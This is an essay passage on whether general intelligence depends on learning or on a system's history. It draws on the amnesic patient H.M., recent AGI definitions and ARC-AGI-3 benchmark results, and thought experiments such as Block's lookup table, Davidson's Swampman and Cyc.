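In 1946 the psychologist Herbert Woodrow reviewed a series of experiments, several of them his own, on whether intelligence is the ability to learn. Typically, students took an intelligence test and then practised simple tasks, such as adding numbers or crossing out particular letters, over many sessions. The experimenter correlated the students' gains (last score minus first) with their intelligence scores. The correlations were mostly small and often close to 0. Students who improved a lot at one task also didn't reliably improve a lot at another. Woodrow concluded that intelligence is not the ability to learn, and he doubted that there is any single ability to learn.

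This conclusion is less secure than it looks because gains are calculated by subtracting the first scores from the last. Suppose intelligence scores correlate 0.5 with both the first and last scores, and both sets of scores are equally spread out. The correlation between intelligence and gains is then proportional to $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, even though the more intelligent students tend to do better throughout. Some of them may start ahead because they quickly learned a good method from the instructions and the first few items, but this learning counts as prior ability in the experiment.

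Gains are also noisy. If 90% of the variation in each set of scores reflects real differences between students, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.8, then the share of real differences in the gains is only

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 0.5.$$

If improvement scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 between intelligence and improvement would appear as about 0.28 ($0.4 \times \sqrt{0.5}$), even if the intelligence test were perfectly reliable.

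Later researchers avoided the subtraction by using material that nobody could know in advance. In 2006, Williams and Pearlberg showed people a list of words, one at a time. For each word, three keys each brought up a different second word, and people had to learn which key produced which word. Those who learned faster tended to do better on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns. In 2009, Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 169 adolescents a set of learning tasks that included this one. The learning scores helped predict general intelligence even after the researchers allowed for processing speed and working memory, the amount someone can hold and manipulate in mind at once.

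More intelligent people tend to learn some kinds of material faster, though the correlation is far from perfect. A correlation among healthy people can't show what would happen to someone's intelligence if they lost most of their ability to learn.

### The patient H.M.

Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008, had severe epilepsy. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. had fewer seizures afterwards but could form almost no new lasting memories. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, he had already forgotten a conversation from just before he entered the room.

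Scoville and Milner published his test results in 1957. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, on a scale where the average is 100. On a memory test with the same average, he scored 67. His IQ may have risen only because he was having fewer seizures, but there was no sign that it had fallen.

H.M. could still learn things while he kept his mind on them. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and about fifteen minutes later he still knew it. He explained that the digits add up to 17, that taking away the 8 leaves 9, and that 9 splits into 5 and 4. Soon after his attention moved elsewhere, he had forgotten the number, the scheme, and that anyone had asked him to remember anything.

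He could also learn motor skills and retain them. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward at first. Over three days of practice he made far fewer errors, and he kept his improvement from one day to the next. Each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

If H.M. was still generally intelligent after the operation, then general intelligence doesn't require the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge of facts and events. Someone who defines intelligence in terms of learning could dispute that he was. Each item on an IQ test takes minutes at most, and many draw on knowledge H.M. had acquired before 1953, so the test could hardly have detected what he had lost. He also depended on other people's care for the rest of his life.

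It would still be odd to say that he stopped being intelligent in 1953, since he could follow a conversation, do crosswords and invent a scheme for remembering 584. But he could no longer do tasks that depended on remembering their earlier parts and took longer than he could stay focused. A performance definition that includes such tasks would count him as less generally intelligent than before, even though his IQ hadn't fallen.

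H.M.'s case doesn't support the idea that intelligence could survive without any learning. He had to take in the instructions for each test and use them a moment later. Someone who could take in nothing new, even for a few seconds, couldn't follow a sentence to its end. H.M. had also spent 27 years acquiring his abilities, so his case can't show whether anyone could be intelligent without ever having learned.

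### Learning as one item on a list

H.M. would not meet one of the most detailed definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by using statistics to work out which mental tests measure the same thing. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and an AI must score 100 to count as AGI.

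| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe long-term memory storage as the capability to "continually learn new information". In their sample questions, the system has to name someone it met yesterday, or produce a balance sheet in a format it discussed with the user earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. Temporary learning counts for much less. One of the ten reasoning points is for tasks like the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".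 GPT-5 didn't earn that point either. Both models are now old, and in August 2026 the project's website still gave no scores for newer ones.

H.M. would have lost most of the 10 points for storage, and a person blind from birth would lose the points for visual processing, so neither could score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their definition for machines and don't claim that such people lack general intelligence. But then a score of 100 must indicate something narrower than general intelligence, namely the full set of abilities that a well-educated adult usually has.

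A total score also depends on how one combines the parts. Adding the ten scores lets a system make up for a weakness with strengths elsewhere, so GPT-5 gets 57% despite its zero for storage. Multiplying them and taking the tenth root (the geometric mean) gives it 0%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for storage, its sum would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from 0% to about 49%. The psychology of human abilities doesn't determine which rule is right for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, makes the same criticism of the weights and the aggregation rule, which it calls discretionary.

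Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties, along with perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose to test a system on each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report where the system falls in the human range for each faculty, without combining the results into a total.

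Burnell and colleagues distinguish six kinds of learning, including learning from rewards, learning by watching others and learning a skill by practice. They count failing to take in a new fact as a failure of learning, and losing it later as a failure of memory. By that distinction, H.M.'s trouble with the number 584 was mostly a failure of memory. They note in a footnote that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that "truly robust and adaptive behavior" calls for learning that the system retains.

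They judge what a system accomplishes, not how, so it can store a lesson in its parameters or in a file of notes, as long as the people it is compared with get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and worry that it might pass broader tasks through "compensatory strategies". Looking up yesterday's conversation in a transcript is plausibly one such strategy, though people do much the same when they consult a diary.

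According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is a demanding standard if "humans" means the median person on every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true proportion is higher, but more than half of people would still be below the median on at least one. Burnell and colleagues also concede that researchers haven't yet established how much a weakness in a given faculty matters for practical tasks.

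A low score on one ability should lower the overall score in proportion to how much else fails because of it. A system with no sense of smell loses very little, but one that can't retain anything can't do most jobs, because most jobs build on earlier work. Unlike the other abilities, learning can also repair weaknesses in the rest. A system that learns well can get better at mathematics or at reading faces, whereas being good at mathematics doesn't improve its hearing.

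### Whether AGI requires continual learning

In 2025 several prominent people in AI argued that continual learning was the main thing language models lacked. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote that June that human employees are useful less because of their raw intellect than because they build up context, examine their own failures and keep making small improvements. A model might do better than an average person on the first day, he argued, but it would still be at that level months later. He compared working with such a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing better instructions for the next one, who has also never played. Nobody would learn to play this way, however carefully the teacher revised the instructions.

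Patel accepted that models become more useful during a session as they pick up what the user wants, but noted that they lose this understanding when the session ends. He doubted that written summaries could preserve it, since much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how systems learn from reward), went further on Patel's podcast that September. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, not to achieve goals in the world, whereas animals learn from the consequences of what they do. In his view, a system that could learn continually wouldn't need a special training phase. So Sutton treats learning, but not a separate training phase, as essential to intelligence.

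Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that the usual idea of AGI is too demanding. If AGI means a mind that already knows how to do every job, he said, a human being would not qualify, because people lack most of that knowledge and rely on continual learning. He preferred to aim for a mind that can *learn* to do every job, like a very able and eager fifteen-year-old who then goes out to work.

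Patel's argument is the most concrete of the three, but it is about usefulness. It shows that a system without continual learning would struggle to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, or any other performance definition that covers long jobs. In this argument, continual learning is a means of doing the work, so Patel would have no complaint about the usefulness of a system that already knew everything it would ever need. Sutskever's point that no person has such a finished mind is a reason not to require one, but it doesn't show that a finished mind would be unintelligent.

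The opposing view is that breadth is enough, especially if a model can also learn from its current input. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, though they were barely articulate. In his view, a system's intelligence is separate from its generality. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Language models are trained only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. In humans, such abilities don't all depend on language, since some people can still do mathematics or compose music after brain damage has destroyed their language.

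Joscha Bach, another researcher in Musser's article, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. This standard requires efficient learning, so an old scholar who has read a great deal but learns slowly would do badly on it.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) grants that large models cover an enormous range of tasks but objects that they can't change their own structure. A language model that faces a problem better suited to a decision tree, a simple branching set of rules, "does not become a decision tree". That is true of the model's network, but the model can write a decision tree program and run it if the software around it allows. People also use spreadsheets without their brains taking on the structure of a spreadsheet.

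H.M. partly supports the case for breadth, because he had wide knowledge, could learn for as long as he paid attention, and remained intelligent. But models and H.M. retain different things. He kept new motor skills but lost new facts, many of which a notebook could have stored for him. A model with a file of notes can retain facts easily, but it less easily retains a skill that nobody can write down. Playing the saxophone, Patel's example, is a skill that H.M. might have learned and a note-taking model might not.

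### How much a model learns from its input

Whether breadth plus in-context learning is enough for general intelligence depends partly on how good in-context learning is. Work by Wies et al. and Dherin et al. does not settle how much of the improvement comes from new information in the prompt and how much from existing abilities that the prompt activates.

In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared in-context learning with further training. They made up facts using nonsense words, so that a model couldn't already know them from its earlier training. They either put the facts in the model's input or trained the model further on them, then asked for conclusions that the facts implied but didn't state. For example, if one made-up creature is more dangerous than another, the second must be less dangerous than the first. Models generally, though not always, drew such conclusions more flexibly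 from facts in their input than from facts in their training. This result counts against the assumption that only a change to the parameters is real learning, since changing the parameters often produced poorer understanding.

Adrian de Wynter reached a less favourable conclusion the same year in a large study, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* He argued that in-context learning does count as learning in the mathematical sense. But after accounting for memorisation and differences in prompt wording, he found that models generalised only to a limited extent to unfamiliar tasks. They relied heavily on regularities in the prompt, did worse when the test items differed from the examples in certain ways, and performed quite differently on formally similar tasks.

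The two studies are compatible. Models can learn new facts and use them flexibly when the facts resemble what they already know how to handle, but they are less reliable at learning an unfamiliar procedure from examples. Both results are consistent with in-context learning being a form of learning. Students who study a method through worked examples have learned something, even if not enough to pass an exam that changes the format.

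Both studies also gave the model ready-made examples. In most of life, a learner has to find information for itself and remember it.

### Games without instructions

The test ARC-AGI-3 requires both intelligence and the ability to learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to experiment to find out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. The games draw only on basic assumptions of the kind that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. To get 100%, a system must finish every level in no more actions than the median for the people who completed that level, from a sample of about 500 members of the public.

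The average person scores below 100% because the standard is based only on people who finished the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score at about 48% on the public games.

OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which could finish commercial video games, scored only 13.3% on the public set. Its engineers found two causes in the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from the record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the earlier reasoning and replaced the deleted history with a summary, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

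In September 2026, ARC Prize compared two similar harnesses for OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, this time on its unpublished games. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model selected. The other, the "Provider Adapter", preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long histories.

| Model and amount of reasoning | Games | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
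|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Unpublished | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Unpublished | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Unpublished | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the unpublished games, although the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in a few months.

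In each row of the table, the parameters and the games are the same, and the main difference is how much of its own experience the model can keep. This is close to a controlled experiment on memory loss, and it shows that the ability to do tasks of this length depends in large part on keeping what one has learned. That mattered more than extra reasoning, since Astra did better with preserved context and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The gain in the last row is a little puzzling, because a model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to preserve. The compressed history, or some other difference between the harnesses, presumably explains most of that gain.

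Astra also learned from little experience. With its reasoning preserved and set to the maximum, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and Astra's results proved that expectation wrong. However, the count includes only moves in the game and not computation, which cost about $17,000 for that run. Anyone who agrees with Byrnes that mental rehearsal should count as practice will therefore be less impressed.

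#### The part played by the harness

A harness can also contain the results of other people's learning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game using a harness that people had built for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game using the same harness. Its builders had worked out how to play the first game, and nothing they put into the harness helped with the second.

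Preserving a model's reasoning, by contrast, adds no knowledge of any game. Other harnesses fall in between. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They report about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models' parameters. The results come from the public games, and ARC Prize hasn't verified them. Where a first attempt scored below 80, the team ran a second model or setting and kept the better score.

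Here people supplied a method of learning, but the models still had to work out the rules of each game. Schools do something similar when they teach children to form a hypothesis and test it. Astra seems to need less of this help. On the standard harness, it invented its own compact notation for tracking objects, rules and unfinished plans. In another setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting their patrols. Those programs are skills it acquired during the game and stored outside its parameters, which partly answers the worry that notes can hold only facts.

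#### What the result leaves open

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said after the launch that he personally thought AGI had arrived, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia said that it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. For example, a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra only helped check it.

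ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was one. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules with no randomness, and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. That requirement is debatable, because nobody tests people after removing their memory of what they were thinking a moment ago. H.M. would probably have done badly at any game too long for him to hold in mind.

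ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a model with fixed parameters can learn something new when a task requires it. It doesn't settle the dispute over continual learning, because a system could forget each game as soon as it ended without losing points. A test of what Patel and Sutskever have in mind would need tasks that run for weeks, with later tasks depending on lessons from earlier ones, including lessons that are hard to write down. Burnell and colleagues list learning among the faculties for which existing tests have large gaps.

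## Lookup tables, sudden duplicates and hand-built minds

Cases like H.M. and Astra can't settle the origin question, because every system that people regard as generally intelligent has a long past. So philosophers have imagined systems that behave as an intelligent person would but came about in some other way.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The lookup table that Maudlin raised against Chen and colleagues is a well-known example that Ned Block worked out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block starts from every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is huge but finite. A large team of programmers keeps only the conversations in which everything the second party types is sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write those that one particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

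They record all these conversations on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

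1. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity for an hour, and a larger one could have it for any fixed length of time.
3. The machine isn't intelligent. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity.

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He also extends the argument beyond conversation. An intelligent creature could have eyes that sent its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series fit into an hour, so a table could also list a robot's response to anything it might see in that time.

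A learning definition doesn't exclude the machine on its own either. If the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name ten minutes later, the machine will answer correctly, because every stored conversation that begins that way continues sensibly. Experience has improved its answers, so this counts as temporary learning in the sense used here. The tape is a policy with a reply for every possible history, so by any purely behavioural test the machine can learn everything Aunt Bertha could learn in an hour. To exclude it, a learning definition needs a further condition, such as Chollet's requirement that the system cope with situations its developers didn't foresee.

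#### The mechanism and its history

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers, which sounds like a claim about the machine's past. His chess example sounds like one too. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play is no evidence that he is intelligent, because the grandmasters are doing the thinking.

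But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers whose intelligence it could echo. It is unintelligent because its information processing is so elementary. He also denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents who worked hard to bring it out.

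| What the system does now | People made it | It appeared by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up stored replies | Not intelligent, according to Block | Not intelligent, according to Block |
| Learns and solves problems | Intelligent, according to Block | Swampman's case, which philosophers dispute |

The answer in the first row is the same for both histories. So if Block is right, his machine shows that a definition of intelligence has to include how a system works now, but it gives no reason to include how the system came to be.

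### Whether such a table could exist

Block discusses an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations. A smaller machine would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, which still leaves $10^{750}$ conversations.

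The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful estimate. He allows the judge 500 characters per turn, mostly made up of the 10,000 commonest words, which comes to about $10^{367}$ possible messages. After roughly 50 exchanges, the table has about $10^{17{,}500}$ entries. (Exactly 50 would give $10^{18{,}350}$, but at this scale it hardly matters.)

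Stuart Shieber, another computer scientist, asked how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. If each second of conversation carries $\beta$ bits of information, there are $2^{\beta t}$ possible conversations of $t$ seconds. A store of radius $r$ holds $\alpha r^3$ bits, where $\alpha$ depends on how densely it packs them. Even at only one bit per conversation, the machine needs

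$$2^{\beta t} \le \alpha r^3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \le \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}.$$

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber assumes 200 words a minute at 5 bits per word, so $\beta$ is about 16.7. He also makes the very generous assumption that the store packs a bit into every cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across. A store as big as the universe could then support a test of about 37 seconds, and making its radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more reasonable density of a terabit per cubic centimetre would support a test of less than 6 seconds.

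Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is a fair reply. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that the machine is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that passing still rules out memorisation for any machine that could physically exist. He adds that this defeats only Block's objection and doesn't prove that the test is sufficient. People who want a definition for sorting real machines can therefore ignore the table, at least for long tests, but it remains a problem for anyone trying to say what intelligence *is*.

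#### The room that does sums

Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, uses addition to show how large a lookup table can get. He imagines someone who can't add sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book in the room gives the total for every possible list. It would need $10^{200}$ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, so the book can't exist.

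Another book, about the size of a pamphlet, has a table of single-digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and four short procedures for carrying digits and working through the columns from right to left. Levesque says that someone who memorised the huge book would only be looking up totals, but someone who memorised the pamphlet would know how to add, even if he had never heard of addition and didn't realise he was doing it.

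The pamphlet covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque admits that it is a "courtesy" to call this knowing how to add, but justifies it on the grounds that the procedures can easily be extended to lists of any length, with perhaps one more page. The huge book has no such extension. This difference depends on the two books as they are now, not on whether the person learned the pamphlet's rules over several years at school or read them that morning.

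Levesque concludes that anyone who gets the totals right without outside help must be adding, because once the table is too big, the only option is to take the numbers apart and combine the pieces. He then argues that nobody could fake conversation in Chinese either, since it is far more complicated than these sums. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is only an analogy, because people know the steps of addition and have no comparable account of conversation. There may be ways to talk sensibly that involve neither a table nor anything people would call understanding.

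#### Adding a condition about size

A definition could also exclude the lookup table by requiring that a system's resources not grow exponentially with the length of the task. In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson stressed how fast such a table grows. Every further exchange multiplies its size, while a person can talk for twice as long without needing a bigger brain.

Block had already heard a similar proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Block replied that anyone who accepts it concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. This is correct, but the condition is mild. It rules out a lookup table without requiring a brain or a training process.

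Block also described a robot that would meet the condition. Its computer predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in their body. He suggested that the robot wouldn't be thinking, even though it behaved exactly as the person would. This example is much less convincing than the table, because the calculation has to reproduce everything that goes on in a thinking brain. Block made a similar suggestion about a robot that works from a theory of the person's psychology, and Shieber reports that Block later said this claim went too far.

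#### Whether the table might be intelligent after all

McDermott challenges the premise that the table isn't intelligent, which hardly anyone else disputes. He assumes that an ordinary program could model Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to be as intelligent as she is. An automatic procedure then rewrites this program. Wherever the program would wait for the judge's input, the procedure adds a separate branch for every possible message, computes the program's reply in advance, and does the same for the next exchange. Software engineers use modest versions of this rewriting to make programs faster. Because the test lasts only an hour, the procedure eventually finishes, and the result is equivalent to Block's table. The rewriting never changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence could have disappeared.

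A single grain of sand isn't a heap, even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one, so the lack of a sharp boundary isn't a good argument. A better objection is that the procedure has to work out Aunt Bertha's side of every possible conversation before the judge arrives. If any thinking occurs, it occurs then, and the finished table is a record of it, just as a written proof is a record of someone's mathematics.

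McDermott, however, excludes from the test any table written entirely by actors, because he says it only transmits their thoughts. If an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies live, the judge would be talking to the actor. The same would be true if a vast team of actors prepared replies to everything the judge might say next, or stayed two or three exchanges ahead. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough to matter.

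McDermott's position is awkward because the actors' table and the rewritten program could be identical in every entry, yet he would admit only one of them to the test. So for him a table's history matters, at least to whose intelligence the judge is meeting. Block's view is simpler because it treats identical tables alike.

### Swampman

McDermott mentions that a table could also arise by chance, and compares this to Swampman, a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys the body of Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's matter rearranges itself into an exact physical copy of him. The copy leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and writes what look like philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference.

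Davidson argued that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. He can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he never learned the word in the presence of houses. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a person's words and thoughts are about depends on that person's past dealings with the world.
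2. Swampman has no past dealings with anything.
3. So his words, and whatever goes on in his head, are not about anything.
4. A thought has to be about something.
5. So Swampman has no thoughts.

The first premise is plausible for some words. When Swampman says "my mother", it is hard to see what could connect the phrase to Davidson's mother. The premise is less plausible for "seven" or "if", which don't seem to get their meaning from encounters with particular things. If Swampman writes a new, valid proof in arithmetic, it is strange to insist that nothing in it is about numbers.

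#### Why some philosophers want a past

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske gave more systematic reasons for thinking that content depends on history. Both started from the fact that thoughts can be wrong. A fuel gauge that shows half full when the tank is empty is wrong because its function is to show how much fuel there is. If lightning had assembled a similar car in a scrapyard, its gauge would have no function, so it wouldn't be wrong wherever the needle pointed.

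In Millikan's theory, the functions of mental states ultimately come from natural selection. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and have offspring with similar hearts. Likewise, the mechanisms that produce beliefs have a function because of what such mechanisms did for our ancestors. Swampman has no ancestors, so on this theory he has no beliefs. Millikan had reached this conclusion about an accidental double in 1984, though she allowed that the double might be just as conscious as the original.

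Dretske holds that learning can also give a brain state its function. Suppose a state in an animal's brain happens to occur when a predator is near. The animal learns to run when that state occurs, and it learns this because the state correlates with predators. From then on, the state has the function of indicating predators, and it can be wrong.

These theories try to say what a state is supposed to indicate. Without such an account, it is hard to explain why a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has mistaken it for a fly, rather than correctly detected a small dark moving object. But the past these theories require needn't involve training, or even belong to the individual. On Millikan's theory, copies can inherit their functions from what they were copied from, so a copy of Gubrud's machine would have the same contents as the original, even though nobody trained the copy. Only a duplicate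 that arose by coincidence would lack those contents, and anyone is unlikely to build or meet one.

#### Whether intelligence needs a past too

Davidson's argument applies to intelligence only if we add the premise that nothing without thoughts can be intelligent. This is true by definition for Block, who uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason. But the definitions of general intelligence considered so far concern what a system can do or how well it can learn. By those standards Swampman is exactly as intelligent as Davidson was, since he would get the same marks in a logic exam and learn Go at the same speed.

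Swampman would do worse than Davidson on one kind of question, about his own past. If someone asked where he was born, he would give Davidson's birthplace, which is wrong for him. But a person whose parents had lied about where they were born would make the same kind of mistake, and nobody would call that person less intelligent.

Someone who agrees with Davidson can object that Swampman doesn't do any of these tasks. If his marks on paper mean nothing, he hasn't proved a theorem or answered a question, any more than the wind has when it happens to blow leaves into the shape of "12". This objection has some force when the task is to say something, but much less when the task is to repair a bridge, because whether the bridge holds doesn't depend on what the repairer's thoughts are about. Even when the task is to prove a theorem, a mathematician could read what Swampman wrote, check it and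 use it. And unlike the leaves, Swampman would go on to produce correct answers to new questions.

Dretske's theory also suggests that Swampman would start to acquire thoughts once he had learned something. Suppose this takes a month, and that he scores 95% in a logic examination on both the first day and the last. If intelligence requires thoughts, he became intelligent during that month without getting better at logic. A philosopher can use "intelligence" this way, but the word then wouldn't help predict what Swampman could do. It seems better to say that general intelligence doesn't need a past, even if meaning does.

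### Writing a mind by hand

People have tried to build an intelligent machine without having it learn most of what it knows. In the 1950 paper that introduced his test, Alan Turing considered writing the program for an adult mind directly. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the test. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

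Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. This is an early argument for machine learning, and is often quoted as one, but the reason he gives here is practical. He doesn't say that the machine built by the sixty programmers would be any less intelligent than the educated one. Both would take the same test, and the judge wouldn't consider how either was made.

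Turing's practical argument has since become much stronger. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16,000 times as much storage as he expected. Even if his sixty workers knew what to write, they would need 800,000 years to write it.

The largest attempt to supply a machine with knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote down common-sense facts and rules, such as that people stay dead once they have died, in a logical language, and a separate program drew conclusions from them. Over about four decades, Cyc grew to tens of millions of such statements and took about 2,000 person-years of work, roughly two-thirds of Turing's estimate of 3,000. Cyc found some commercial uses but never came close to holding an ordinary conversation.

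Lenat hoped that after the first decade or so of hand-coding, Cyc would know enough to learn by reading, and that people would then only have to help it. So even in the most determined attempt to do without learning, hand-coding was meant to get learning started.

Cyc's disappointing results are good evidence that people can't write down most of what they know, or at least not quickly enough, but they are no evidence that a hand-written mind would lack intelligence if someone finished one. Such a mind could also learn if its programmers wrote learning procedures into it, as somebody did for the program that chooses between two levers.

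### Whether intelligence can be specified like addition

In his 2007 essay *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky satirised attempts like these. He imagines a world in which people evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Their philosophers write down formulas like "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen", and their pocket calculators contain giant tables of sums that somebody typed in by hand. Their experts disagree about how to achieve "general addition". Some want to evolve an arithmetician, others want arithmetic to emerge from the bottom up, and others blame a lack of computing power, since the brain has trillions of synapses.

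What they are all missing is an understanding of what addition is. In the real world, two equations are enough. If $S(b)$ stands for the number after $b$, then

$$a + 0 = a, \qquad a + S(b) = S(a + b).$$

We can find 3 + 2 by applying the second rule twice, which gives $S(3+1)$ and then $S(S(3+0))$. The first rule turns this into $S(S(3))$, which is 5. These equations determine the sum of any two whole numbers without referring to whoever or whatever does the adding. A child who learned the method at school, a calculator whose engineers designed it into the circuits and a network that picked it up from examples can all compute this function, so whether a system can add doesn't depend on how it acquired the ability.

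General intelligence has no specification as good as the one for addition. Everyone agrees on the right answer to each addition problem, and an engineer can prove that a circuit produces it. Many tasks that call for general intelligence, such as comforting a friend or planning a city, have no single right answer. Legg and Hutter's formula comes closest because, like the specification for addition, it ignores how an agent arose. But its results depend on the choice of reference machine, and no program can calculate them.

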